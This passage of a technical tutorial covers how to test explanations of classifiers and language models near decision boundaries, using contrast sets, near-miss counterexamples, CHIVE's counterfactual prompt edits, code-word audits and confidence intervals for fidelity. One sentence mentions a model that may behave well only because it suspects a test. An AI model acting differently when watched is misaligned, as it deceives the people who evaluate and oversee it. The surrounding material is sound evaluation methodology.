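The labels should come from the model rather than the tree. If the model answers "no" for cloth-interior cars at both 40 and 41 mpg, its threshold is somewhere else, and a binary search over mpg can find it. Pando's filter would discard the car at 40 as a mistake, but that car is evidence of where the model's boundary lies. A language model also reads numbers as text, so its answers may switch back and forth around a threshold instead of changing once. Querying several consecutive values on each side would reveal this, while a single pair could miss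 it.

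## Text inputs: minimal edits and near misses

Pando's car descriptions are text, but each one has the same ten fields, so a tester can change the mpg from 40 to 41 and leave the rest alone. Film reviews and chatbot prompts have no such fields, so a tester has to edit their wording, and there is no agreed measure of how much an edit changes a text.

### Small edits in place of small distances

Counting changed words is a poor way to measure how close two texts are. Adding one word turns "the film is good" into its opposite, "the film is not good", while "I enjoyed this picture" shares no words with the original and means nearly the same. Text also has no arbitrarily small changes, because nothing lies between "good" and "not good". A tester therefore has to treat the boundary as a set of close pairs, as with Casper's integers, and needs something other than word counts to decide which pairs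 are close.

In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) have people who know the task take a text from an existing test set and make a small, meaningful edit that usually changes the correct label. In a task about the order of events, for example, they changed "once she was picked as a NASA astronaut" to "before she was picked", which reverses the order. The edited versions of a text form its contrast set.

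Gardner and colleagues built contrast sets for ten data sets, typically spending one to three minutes on each edit. The models did much worse on the edited texts. The language model BERT classified 93.8% of the original film reviews correctly but 84.2% of the edited ones. On a reading test that involves arithmetic, another model's F1 score fell from 79.9 to 54.2. People did almost as well on the edited film reviews (93.9%) as on the originals (94.3%).

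An adversarial example is nearly the opposite, because it changes the model's output while the correct label stays the same.

### The model's output as the reference

A contrast set tests a model against the correct labels. To test an explanation on the same texts, the tester runs the model on each original and its edited version, then compares the explanation's predictions with the model's outputs.

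In one of the ten tasks, a parser must attach a phrase beginning with "with" to the word it modifies. In "they demanded talks with local US commanders", that word is "talks", but in "they demanded talks with great urgency", it is "demanded". The parser got both versions right in only 17.3% of 150 such pairs. Gardner and colleagues infer that it relies mostly on the words before the phrase and ignores what follows "with".

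The explanation that the parser attaches each phrase according to meaning would therefore correctly predict both outputs in only 17.3% of pairs. The explanation that it ignores the words after "with" describes a worse parser, but it correctly predicts that most of these edits don't change the output.

Each edit in a contrast set is meant to cross the correct decision boundary, but the model's boundary may be elsewhere. BERT got both versions of a review right in 77.8% of pairs, so in up to 22.2% of pairs the edit reversed the correct label without changing BERT's output. Those pairs are useful for testing explanations because they contradict any explanation in which BERT understands the whole review.

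Asking the model to write the edits itself is unreliable. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) reports that when language models explain a prediction by editing the input, the edit usually changes their answer but is much larger than necessary. When asked for the smallest possible edit, they usually change too little and their answer stays the same. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) therefore measures separately whether an edit flips the prediction and how close it stays to the original. The tester has to run the model on each edited input, whoever wrote the edit, to learn which side of the boundary it is on.

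### "Stop" after "don't" or "won't"

A near miss is an input that closely resembles inputs that produce a certain output but does not produce that output. Near misses matter most when an explanation is too broad.

In 2024, EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, tested written explanations of the features that sparse autoencoders find inside language models. One example is a feature that is active on the word "stop", but only after "don't" or "won't". An explanation of this feature works as a classifier that predicts whether the feature is active in a given text. Its precision is the share of its "active" predictions that are right, and its recall is the share of active texts that it identifies. The explanation "active on 'stop'" is too broad, so it has high recall but low precision. "Active on 'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow because it misses "won't", so it has high precision but low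 recall.

Suppose a test uses 50 texts that activate the feature, half with "don't stop" and half with "won't stop", and 50 that don't activate it. Hardly any of the inactive texts will contain "stop" if they are chosen at random, but all of them will if they are near misses such as "please stop" and "the bus stop".

| Explanation: active on | Recall | Precision, random texts | Precision, near misses | Fidelity, random texts | Fidelity, near misses |
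|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "stop" | 100% | about 100% | 50% | about 100% | 50% |
| "stop" after "don't" | 50% | 100% | 100% | 75% | 75% |
| "stop" after "don't" or "won't" | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With random texts, the broad explanation looks as good as the correct one and better than the narrow one. Near misses reveal the broad explanation's errors but not those of the narrow one, which fails only on active texts with "won't", so the test also needs varied texts that activate the feature. The broad explanation's 50% precision would be higher if the test included fewer near misses.

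EleutherAI's main test used 50 active texts and 20 random inactive ones per feature, and the group acknowledged that random counterexamples are weak evidence of precision. It also tried counterexamples that activate a similar feature, an idea that later work has developed. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) scores each explanation separately on random inactive texts and on these harder counterexamples. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) pairs a text that activates the feature with one that activates a similar feature, and checks whether a judge can use the explanation to tell them apart.

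Near misses must also resemble the active texts in format. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) examined a test in which a scorer judges whether the correct words in a text are marked. In the GPT-2 runs, the wrongly marked texts averaged 3.6 marks and the correctly marked ones 1.9, so a scorer could do well by counting marks without using the explanation.

### CHIVE: finding odd behaviour and editing the prompt

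The examples so far test explanations of a fixed task or a single feature. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, test explanations of unexpected behaviour in ordinary chatbot conversations, where nobody planted a rule and nobody knows the cause in advance. Their system, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), came out of the Anthropic Fellows Program in August 2026. It works in four steps:

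1. It runs a language model 30 times on each of several thousand prompts, mostly from real conversations.
2. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the responses, picks out unexpected behaviour that occurs at least 30% of the time, and writes a yes/no question that identifies it.
3. An agent edits the prompt in 10 to 15 different ways to find the cause, and collects 30 new responses to each version. Another model answers the yes/no question for every response, which gives the rate of the behaviour before and after each edit.
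4. A judge scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation, and CHIVE keeps the investigations with high scores.

In one investigation, the model Gemma-3-27B explained code containing the function randomNum(max, min). The function takes a random whole number from 0 to max − 1 and adds min, so randomNum(10, 2) returns values from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9, and made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 responses. The agent concluded that the parameter names had caused the mistake. The table shows some of the edits that led to this conclusion.

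| Edit to the prompt | Rate of the mistake (87% before the edit) |
|---|---|
| Rename max and min to a and b | 3% |
| Rename only min, to offset | 7% |
| Rename only max, to a | 17% |
| Rename them to range and offset | 20% |
| Ask Gemma to look for bugs | 43% |
| Rename them to upper and lower | 57% |
| Add a comment saying what each parameter does | 73% |
| Show the function without the surrounding code | 93% |

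The last two edits barely change the output, but they are as informative as the first. One possible explanation for the mistake is that the surrounding animation code confused Gemma. This predicts that the mistake will disappear when the function stands alone, so only an edit with no effect can refute it. Another is that Gemma cannot do this arithmetic at all. This predicts that no edit will help, and renaming the parameters refutes it.

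CHIVE therefore takes up to two edits of each kind from every investigation and turns each into a claim that the edit changes the rate of the behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. The claim counts as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15. In the randomNum case, renaming the parameters to upper and lower changed the rate by 30 points, so a claim about that edit would count as neither true nor false. The false claims are near misses rather than arbitrary claims because they are hypotheses that the agent thought worth testing.

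For Gemma, 4,714 prompts led to 1,408 investigations and 4,433 claims. Karvonen and colleagues kept 1,294 of the claims for the main test, after removing those with vague mechanisms, balancing true and false claims, and dropping edits that they could not reproduce or that changed several things at once. Of the remaining edits, 682 changed the behaviour and 612 did not, so always predicting a change would be right 53% of the time.

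### Tools that read activations gave no uplift

Karvonen and colleagues used these claims to test three interpretability tools. An AI agent read the conversation and estimated the probability that each claim was true. In some runs, it could also make up to five calls to one of the tools. All three tools read the model's activations, which are the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. An activation oracle answers questions about the activations, a natural-language autoencoder describes them in words, and a sparse autoencoder lists the active features. The agent could not edit the prompt or the activations, because it could then have run the experiment whose result it had to predict.

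The table shows how well three agents ranked true claims above false ones, measured by AUC.

| Information available to the agent | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

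No tool improved on reading the conversation, and two made Gemini's predictions much worse. The result was the same for a second model, Qwen3-8B, and for all 4,433 Gemma claims without the filters. Allowing more tool calls didn't help either.

The tools did affect the agents' answers. With the natural-language autoencoder, Opus's accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on edits that changed the behaviour and rose from 74% to 81% on edits that did not. The tool had mostly pushed the agent towards predicting "no effect", so a test with only the second kind of edit would have made it look useful.

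Karvonen and colleagues found a likely reason in the tool's descriptions. These usually included both the edited feature of the prompt and the behaviour, which the agent could already see in the conversation. The descriptions explicitly linked the two as cause and effect for only 3 of 479 edits that changed the behaviour.

Giving an agent the model's own explanation of its behavior along with the conversation did not improve the agent's predictions either. Models trained on CHIVE's explanations gave accounts that helped weak agents but misled strong ones, because the accounts made specific claims that were often wrong.

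The scope of the negative result is debatable. In *Pando*, sparse autoencoders also failed to raise accuracy, but relevance patching helped, and CHIVE tested no method of that kind. In the forum version of the work, *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, one of the researchers comments that the test favours methods based on inputs and outputs, since a tester can edit every cause in the prompt. The researcher expects interpretability tools to be most useful where such edits are hard to make, for example when a model may have behaved well only because it suspected a test. This is a reasonable limit on the conclusion, but it is not evidence that the tools work in those cases. In their blog summary, Karvonen and colleagues recommend treating causal claims based on the tools' outputs only as suggestive.

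### Code words and decoys in Jev-style models

CHIVE has ground truth for the effect of each edit, but not for the cause of a behaviour. In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, Delaunay (2026) planted the cause, as Zhong and colleagues did with decision trees, but put the rule in the prompt instead of training it into the model. The audit covers decision models in the style of Jev, which TypeSafe AI released in September 2026. These models return a probability for each option in a fixed list and don't write text.

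Each of the 86 test cases is a routine medical note that the models would normally rate as non-urgent. The question includes a rule that overrides this rating, such as answering "immediate" if the note contains the code word "velvet". Some rules are satisfied by either of two code words or any of three, while others require both of two. In the near-miss cases, the note contains the code word and a decoy that does not satisfy the rule.

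Delaunay then applied four methods that rank the words in the note by their influence on the answer. Leave-one-out deletes one word at a time and records how far the probability falls. LIME and KernelSHAP each fit a linear model to the effects of many deletions. The fourth method is a variant of KernelSHAP that uses log-odds instead of probabilities. For a rule with k code words, the score is the share of the k top-ranked words that are code words.

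| Rule | Answers scored | Leave-one-out | LIME | KernelSHAP | KernelSHAP, log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One code word | 22 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| One code word, with a decoy in the note | 24 | 95.8% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Either of two | 28 | 71.4% | 89.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Any of three | 28 | 64.3% | 57.1% | 100% | 100% |
| Both of two | 26 | 100% | 98.1% | 100% | 98.1% |

The only error on the near misses was one wrong word from leave-one-out in 24 answers, so they revealed very little. The methods failed on rules with interchangeable code words. If either "velvet" or "cobalt" is enough for "immediate" and a note contains both, deleting one leaves the probability of "immediate" at 0.97 or more, so leave-one-out gives both words almost no credit.

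When a minimal edit to one word doesn't change the classifier's output, the word may be irrelevant, or another word may be sufficient on its own to produce that output. The tester has to remove both words to find out.

The near-miss cases were easy partly because each note also contains the real code word, so a method only has to rank that word above the decoy. This is true of both of Delaunay's descriptions of the cases, as 18 notes with a decoy that the prompt mentions and as 16 notes with a look-alike such as "velvety". A note that contained "velvety" but not "velvet" would be a stricter test, equivalent to "please stop" in EleutherAI's example. It would show whether the model itself ignores the look-alike, and it would reveal the error in a written explanation such as "answers 'immediate' to any word beginning with 'velvet'".

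As in *Pando*, the scores cover only answers in which the model followed the planted rule. They also seem to cover only some of those answers. The four models' rule-following rates imply about 529 eligible answers, but the reported counts add up to 148, including 20 answers with the code word in capitals.

Even a perfect ranking does not recover the rule, because two code words share the credit equally whether the rule requires both words or just one of them. To tell these rules apart, Delaunay measured how the effect of deleting one word depends on whether the other is present. With two code words, this measure identified the "either" rule in 82.1% of answers when calculated from probabilities and in all of them when calculated from log-odds.

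### Edits that change more than intended

Gardner and colleagues turned one negative film review positive by rewriting several phrases, including "fails miserably" and "so very little". If BERT's output changes, the tester can't tell which phrase was responsible. The tester can still compare an explanation's prediction for the whole edited review with BERT's output. But if the explanation names a cause, the result may seem to support it when a different edit changed the output.

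CHIVE is especially vulnerable to this problem because its predicting agents see only a description of the edit. If the edit renamed the parameters and also dropped a line of code, but the description mentions only the new names, the agent predicts the result of a different experiment. A model that does not know the result therefore compares the two prompts, describes the difference and flags edits that changed several things. An agent also redoes each described edit in its own way and checks that the effect recurs. Each of these checks removed roughly a tenth of the claims.

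Another safeguard is a control edit that makes the same kind of change but preserves the suspected cause. Renaming `max` and `min` to `upper` and `lower` changes as many names as renaming them to `a` and `b`, but the new names still suggest limits. The mistake occurred in 57% of responses when the names were `upper` and `lower` and in 3% when they were `a` and `b`, so renaming alone cannot account for the whole effect.

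### Models that give different answers to the same prompt

A chatbot usually picks its words partly at random, so its answers can vary even when the prompt stays the same. If it answers "yes" half the time both before and after an edit, a tester who queries each version once will see the answer change half the time. The two prompts will then look like a boundary pair, even though the edit didn't change the probability of either answer. Random answers also limit fidelity. If the model answers "yes" to a prompt 60% of the time, no explanation that predicts a single answer can match more than 60% of its responses on average.

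The reference should therefore be the rate of an answer over repeated queries. In the example with a constant rate of 50%, two versions would differ by 50 percentage points or more about 4% of the time with ten responses each, and less than 0.1% of the time with the 30 that CHIVE uses. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) later ran CHIVE with ten responses per version, which requires fewer queries but produces more false effects.

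CHIVE also leaves out edits that changed the rate by between 15 and 50 points. This makes the labels more reliable but removes many edits with moderate effects, which are probably the hardest to predict. It can also remove edits with clear effects. If a behaviour occurs in 40% of responses, an edit that eliminates it changes the rate by only 40 points, so CHIVE discards it.

A deterministic model can still be unstable. The models in Delaunay's audit return the same probabilities whenever a request is repeated, so one query is enough to establish the output. But reordering the answer options changed 11.1% of the smallest model's answers, though it changed none for one nine-billion-parameter model. For a model like the smallest one, the tester should repeat each query with the options in several orders before attributing a changed answer to an edit.

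## Reporting results from boundary and uniform tests

Readers can't interpret a fidelity score unless they know how the tester measured it. Many papers measure "faithfulness" (how accurately an explanation represents a model's behaviour), but their measures can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) traces these conflicts to choices that testers often leave unstated.

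### Three choices behind every score

The tester must choose which inputs to compare with the explained one, what response from the model counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results into one number. Shanklin and colleagues call these the comparisons, the assessment and the aggregation, and rewrite eight published criteria in this form. Seven of the criteria aggregate results with a mean and one uses a correlation.

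They also construct a small classifier on which three of the criteria disagree. It has four yes/no features. The explained input has "yes" for all four and gets a score of 20. Switching off each feature on its own lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1, respectively. The table compares three attributions for this input.

| Attribution to the four features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
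|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Infidelity is the average squared error when the attribution is used to predict the four single-feature drops. Sufficiency is how far the score falls when the tester keeps only the two top-ranked features, and comprehensiveness is how far it falls when the tester removes them. Each attribution does best on one criterion. The first predicts every single-feature drop exactly but ranks last on sufficiency and comprehensiveness. The example proves that rankings can reverse from one criterion to another, but not that this is common.

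Fidelity depends on the same choices, and changing only one of them can reverse the ranking of two explanations. For the classifier that outputs "yes" above 70, the explanation "above 71" has higher fidelity than "above 70 or below 10" over the whole range, but lower fidelity in the band from 65 to 75.

Averaging errors across applicants can also hide very poor explanations. Suppose one method's explanations are wrong on 5% of the inputs around every applicant, while another's are wrong on half the inputs around 8% of applicants and on none around the rest. The second method has the lower average error, 4% against 5%, even though 8% of applicants get a very poor explanation from it and none do from the first. For this reason, *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) counts the share of explanations whose local error reaches a stated limit instead of averaging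 the errors.

Shanklin and colleagues conclude that no single criterion is the correct one, and that testers have to justify their choice based on the explanation's purpose. Readers can only judge that justification if the tester states all three choices.

### Weighting the strata

A stratum is one of several non-overlapping regions that together cover all the inputs. Suppose a tester uses two strata, the boundary band and everything else, and draws 500 random inputs from each.

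| Stratum | Share of inputs | Tests | Disagreements | Rate | 95% limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary band | 10% | 500 | 50 | 10% | 7.4% to 12.6% |
| Everything else | 90% | 500 | 0 | 0% | at most about 0.6% |

Pooling the 1,000 points gives a disagreement rate of 5%, which is neither the rate in the band nor the rate over all inputs. Half the test points came from the band, which holds only a tenth of the inputs. Weighting each stratum's rate by its share of the inputs, as in the earlier identity, gives an overall rate of 0.10 × 10% + 0.90 × 0% = 1%.

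The band's limits come from the usual formula, which Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends for tests of language models:

rate ± 1.96 × √(rate × (1 − rate) / n).

If 500 tests produce no disagreements, this formula gives 0% ± 0%, as if the tests had proved the explanation perfect. The rule of three is better here. When n independent tests produce no disagreements, it puts the 95% upper limit on the disagreement rate at about 3/n, or 0.6% for 500 tests.

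The formula also works poorly for small samples. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) cites evidence that such intervals are unreliable for evaluations of a few hundred items or fewer. For 2 disagreements in 20 tests, the formula gives limits of −3% and 23%, although a rate can't be negative. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative, gives 3% to 30%.

The overall rate of 1% has limits of 0.7% and 2.0%, found by widening each stratum's limits slightly so that both hold together with 95% confidence. Most of the gap between the estimate and the upper limit comes from the stratum where the tester found no errors, because it holds nine tenths of the inputs. Adding tests in that stratum would narrow the overall range, but narrowing the band's own interval would require more tests in the band.

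A simple random sample of 1,000 inputs would put only about 100 in the band, and the interval there would run from about 4% to 16%. *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation* (2024) finds similar benefits when estimating classifiers' accuracy. Stratified sampling and related methods increased precision tenfold on the CIFAR-10 photographs but only modestly on a data set of car pictures.

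The tester also has to know the weights. If the band is defined by margin, the tester can estimate them just by running the classifier on a large random sample of inputs and counting how many fall in the band. A count of 100 in 1,000 gives a share of 10%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 8% to 12%.

### Points that cannot be reweighted

Weighting works because the tester drew points at random within each stratum. An adversarial attack instead reaches some inputs often and others never, with unknown probabilities, so its results can't be weighted the same way.

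Suppose the tester adds 400 attack points that lie in the band, and the explanation is wrong on 120 of them. Pooling them with the random points gives 170 errors in 900, or 19%, and raises the weighted overall rate from 1% to 1.9%, although neither the explanation nor the population has changed. The report should list the attack's 30% error rate on a separate line, as the rate on points that this attack makes from these starting inputs. Many such points are also off-distribution, which is another reason to report them separately.

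Line searches have the same problem. Even if a tester chooses refused and approved applicants at random, the points where the lines between them cross the boundary are not a random sample of applicants near it. To get boundary points that can count towards an overall rate, a tester can draw a large random sample of real inputs and keep those with a small margin.

### Baselines for each test set

An explanation may score lower at the boundary because the test is harder, not because the explanation is worse there. Suppose the classifier refuses 90% of a uniform sample. Always predicting "refuse" scores 90% on that sample but exactly 50% on boundary pairs, because each pair has one refusal and one approval.

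An explanation that scores 95% on the uniform sample and 80% on the pairs appears to fail near the boundary. To compare the two results, the tester can calculate the share of the baseline's errors that the explanation avoids:

(fidelity − baseline) / (1 − baseline).

By this measure, the explanation does slightly better at the boundary, scoring 60% on the pairs and 50% on the uniform sample. Readers also need the raw score, because the explanation still gets one in five of the paired points wrong, no matter how badly a constant prediction would have done.

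A constant prediction is also the easiest baseline to beat. Comparing a longer explanation with a single-field rule, like those fitted to the Pando models but chosen on separate data, can show whether the extra detail improves prediction.

### Pairs, repeated runs and clusters

The interval formula assumes that every test point is independent. Points with a common origin often aren't, and Miller recommends treating each group of related points as a cluster. The clustered standard error is

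SE(clustered) = √(SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)),

where SE is the ordinary standard error, sᵢ is the score on point i, s̄ is the average score, and the sum runs over every ordered pair of different points in the same cluster. If points in a cluster tend to succeed or fail together, the products are mostly positive and the error grows. Miller found a standard error of 1.34 points instead of 0.44 on DROP, a reading test that asks several questions about each passage.

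With boundary pairs, clustering can instead narrow the confidence interval. In the earlier example, an explanation got both points right in 60 pairs and one point in 40, for a score of 80%. Treating the 200 points as independent gives an interval of 74.5% to 85.5%. Treating each pair as a cluster gives 75.2% to 84.8%. This is slightly narrower because a mistake on one point always came with a correct answer on the other.

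But several pairs may come from the same applicant. If the tester made ten pairs from each of ten applicants, and all the pairs from any one applicant gave the same result, there are only ten independent results, and the interval widens to about 65% to 95%. Even this is probably too narrow, since *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* notes that clustered standard errors tend to be too small when there are few clusters.

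Tests of local explanations almost always produce clustered data, because each explanation is compared with the classifier at many points. Yadav and colleagues tested explanations of 50 inputs on 1,000 points each, which gives 50,000 comparisons but only 50 explanations. If average fidelity were 90% and varied between inputs with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the standard error of that average as an estimate for new inputs would be 1.4 points, whereas treating all the comparisons as independent would give 0.13 points.

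*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) examined coding tests in which each model attempted each of 99 problems five times. Pooling the 495 runs gave an interval that was typically about half as wide as it should have been for a claim about new problems of the same kind, and about twice as wide as necessary for a claim about those 99 problems only. A tester who queries a chatbot 30 times per prompt therefore has to say whether the result is about those prompts or about prompts in general.

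Miller also advises comparing two systems on the same questions by taking the difference on each one, which can show which system is better when separate intervals cannot. Suppose explanation A is wrong on 50 of the 500 band points and explanation B on 35. If the tester treats the two sets of results as independent, the difference of 3 percentage points has an interval of about −0.5 to 6.5, which includes zero. But if both are wrong on 30 of the points, A alone on 20 and B alone on 5, the paired interval is about 1.1 to 4.9, so B is better in the band.

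### What an outside auditor can check

All these calculations assume that the tester can choose the test points. Refused applicants who pool their letters from the bank can't choose them. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg studied how much such a group could find out.

In this setting, an explanation is a region around one person and a simple rule that should predict the classifier's output there. The auditor receives a random sample of people, each with the classifier's decision and an explanation, and must use it to estimate the share of explanations that are wrong on at least a fraction γ of the people in their own region.

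Auditing is difficult because few people in the sample may fall inside any given region. Let λ be the smallest share of the population that any explanation's region contains. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that the necessary sample size grows roughly in proportion to 1/λ. With a much smaller sample, every auditing method has some classifier and set of explanations for which its estimate is wrong at least a third of the time.

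They also give a method that works, which checks some of the explanations against the rest of the sample. Apart from logarithmic factors, it needs about

1/ε₂² + 1/(λγ²ε₁²)

people, where ε₁ is the tolerated relative error in γ and ε₂ is the tolerated error in the final share. For example, take γ = 10%, ε₁ = 50%, ε₂ = 10% and 95% confidence. The method then requires about 2,100 other people in each region it checks. If a region contains one person in 10,000, the auditor needs a sample of about 21 million to expect that many. A cleverer method might need fewer, but the lower bound means that none can avoid the growth with 1/λ in general.

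Regions can be far smaller than that when there are many features. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg describe data on three concentric spheres in d dimensions, where the classifier gives the middle sphere one class and the other two the opposite class. Any linear explanation of a point on the outer sphere either is wrong on at least a sixth of its region or has a region that contains at most 3^(1−d) of the data, which with 20 features is less than one person in a billion.

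This example is extreme, because the spheres almost touch. With 20 features, every point on the outer sphere lies within a millionth of a radius from the decision boundary. Few banks' classifiers can be like that. The paper argues, without measuring the regions, that image explanations are similarly local. *Learning Conditional Averages* (2026) adds theoretical support for the negative result when the local rule is a constant. But how small λ is for a particular bank is still an empirical question, which the bank could answer by publishing the regions.

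Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that groups of users can't verify explanations in high-dimensional settings, and that an auditor needs more access to the model. They leave open what kind of access would be enough. Permission to submit chosen inputs would help a great deal, because the auditor could then fill one region with test points. About 740 queries would estimate the disagreement rate there to within 5 percentage points, whatever the value of λ. This test measures fidelity on constructed inputs instead of real people, and it requires the bank to state the region, which LIME does not provide by default.

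An auditor who has to wait for real decisions similarly needs many of them to test explanations near the boundary. Collecting 500 cases from a band that holds 10% of applicants takes about 5,000 decisions, and 50,000 if the band holds 1%. The bank would also have to disclose margins, because "approve" or "refuse" alone doesn't show which cases are in the band.

### Rare cases and the decisions they affect

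Errors rarely all do the same amount of harm. When they do, the weighted overall rate is the figure to look at. In that case, if very few of a bank's applicants are near the boundary, an explanation that fails only there does little harm.

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, argue that an explanation is valuable only insofar as it improves somebody's decision. Evaluating an explanation therefore requires specifying the possible actions, the unknown facts that matter, and the value of each action in each case. In one of their examples, a physician decides whether to order a biopsy. A biopsy is worth 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not, and doing nothing is worth a fixed amount in between. If that amount is 0.5, the physician should order a biopsy whenever the probability of disease is above 50%.

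An error in the explanation matters here only if it changes the physician's choice, which is most likely for patients whose probability is near 50%. But a wrong choice also does the least harm for those patients. At a probability of 55%, failing to order the biopsy loses 0.05 on average, compared with 0.45 at a probability of 95%. So the decision-theoretic view does not automatically give boundary cases more weight.

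A refused applicant has to decide how much to change before applying again. To be approved, they must cross the decision boundary, even if no applicant was near it the first time. The direction of an error in the explanation's threshold also matters. If the bank's income threshold is 70, an applicant who reads "above 71" earns slightly more than necessary, but one who reads "above 69" may reapply with an income of 69.5 and be refused again.

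Guo and colleagues don't discuss boundary tests, but their approach turns the objection into a calculation:

expected cost = Σ (share of the stratum × disagreement rate × cost per error).

In the stratified example, the band contributes 1% times its harm per error, and the rest contributes at most about 0.54% times its own. The band matters more unless an error elsewhere does nearly twice as much harm. The shares should be based on the people who will use the explanation. For advice on reapplying, those people are refused applicants at the incomes they might reach, whom last year's applicants may not represent well.

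In American credit law, the purpose of an explanation favours the boundary. Lenders must tell refused applicants the principal reasons for the decision. Some methods find these reasons by comparing the applicant with a reference profile that the lender would approve. Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference close to the decision boundary, because the notice should show where the application fell short of approval. One of the two methods in the official commentary compares the applicant with people at or slightly above the passing score. Researchers at Wells Fargo, by contrast, illustrated their procedure with a favourable profile at the 75th percentile of each feature.

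The purpose doesn't settle every choice. Suppose a short credit history and high use of existing credit add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. The Wells Fargo procedure splits the joint effect equally, assigning 2 to each factor, so a notice with two reasons names late payments and enquiries. Correcting either the short history or the high credit use would have lowered the score by 4, more than correcting either reason in the notice. Shanklin and colleagues treat this as an argument against the procedure but don't propose a replacement rule.

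Fidelity, however it is weighted, cannot show whether people make better decisions with the explanation. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which participants tried to spot fake hotel reviews. LIME heatmaps raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points, but heatmaps that highlighted random words raised it by 7, and the two intervals overlapped. A tester who claims that an explanation helps users also has to measure the users' decisions.

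### What to tell the person who gets the explanation

A result such as "90% fidelity within the boundary band" is useful to an auditor but not to most applicants. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) proposes that providers attach to each explanation a short, plain-language card on what the reader can and can't conclude from it.

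Their loan example explains a decision tree trained on German credit data. The card advises a refused applicant to open a savings account and save 100 marks. It says the advice also holds for any larger amount, as long as the applicant doesn't open a checking account. It adds that a change in job or number of dependants may alter the result, but housing and other loans make no difference. It also describes similar applicants who would get the same advice.

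This wording is based on two tests. Günther and colleagues call a counterfactual stable if the classifier approves every input in some box around it, and monotonic in a feature if increasing that feature further never brings back the refusal. They prove that a counterfactual with no stable region, either around itself or around the original applicant, gives no reliable information about the classifier. The card also shows the size of the region, because a stable region too small for anyone to reach is of no practical use.

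A second card helps a doctor interpret SHAP values for a patient's age. A plot of these values can rise with age even where the predicted risk falls, because changing the age may also change the SHAP values of other features. The card therefore takes the patient's 50 nearest neighbours, varies the age of each, and draws one line for the largest change in the prediction and another for the smallest. If the lines are far apart, the doctor should not read the SHAP plot as the effect of age.

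The provider can read the stable region directly from a decision tree's thresholds, but may have to estimate it from samples for a neural network. In that case, saying without qualification that the advice "remains valid" would be an overstatement, so the card should give the confidence level or describe the region as tested instead of guaranteed. It should also give a date and a model version, because the bank may have retrained the classifier by the time the applicant returns.

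Günther and colleagues suggest that cards could help providers meet Article 13 of the EU's AI Act, which requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations that deploy them to interpret their output. Cards could also support the explanations that Article 86 requires for people affected by certain decisions. Günther and colleagues leave user studies to future work, so nobody yet knows whether the cards prevent the misreadings the paper describes.

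### A reporting list with an example

The left column of the table lists what a report for auditors should contain. The right column gives an example for an invented bank that approves applicants with incomes above 70, on a range from 0 to 100, and explains its decisions with the rule "above 71". The counts are what a tester would expect on average.

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Classifier version | Loan model 2.3, in use on 1 December 2026, which gives the same answer every time |
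| Definition of nearness | Distance in income from the classifier's threshold, which a binary search puts at 70.0 |
| Band width | 5 on either side, so the band holds 10% of the range |
| Generator | Independent uniform draws within each stratum, with no attack points |
| Counts and class balance | Band: 250 refused, 250 approved. Rest: 361 refused, 139 approved |
| Baselines | "Always refuse" has a fidelity of 50% in the band and 72% in the rest. "Approve above 50" has 50% and 83% |
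| Disagreement and 95% limits | Band: 10% (7.4% to 12.6%). Rest: 0% (at most 0.6%). Weighted: 1% (0.7% to 2.0%) |
| Clusters | None, as each point is a separate draw and the explanation is the same throughout |

The tester should set the band before seeing any results and should also report results at several widths. Here the results for all widths come from the same 500 band points.

| Distance from the threshold | Points | Disagreements | Rate | 95% limits |
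|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 | 100 | 50 | 50% | 40% to 60% |
| Up to 2.5 | 250 | 50 | 20% | 15% to 25% |
| Up to 5 | 500 | 50 | 10% | 7.4% to 12.6% |

The disagreement rate falls by a factor of five as the band widens, but the number of disagreements stays at 50, so all 50 lie within 1 of the threshold.
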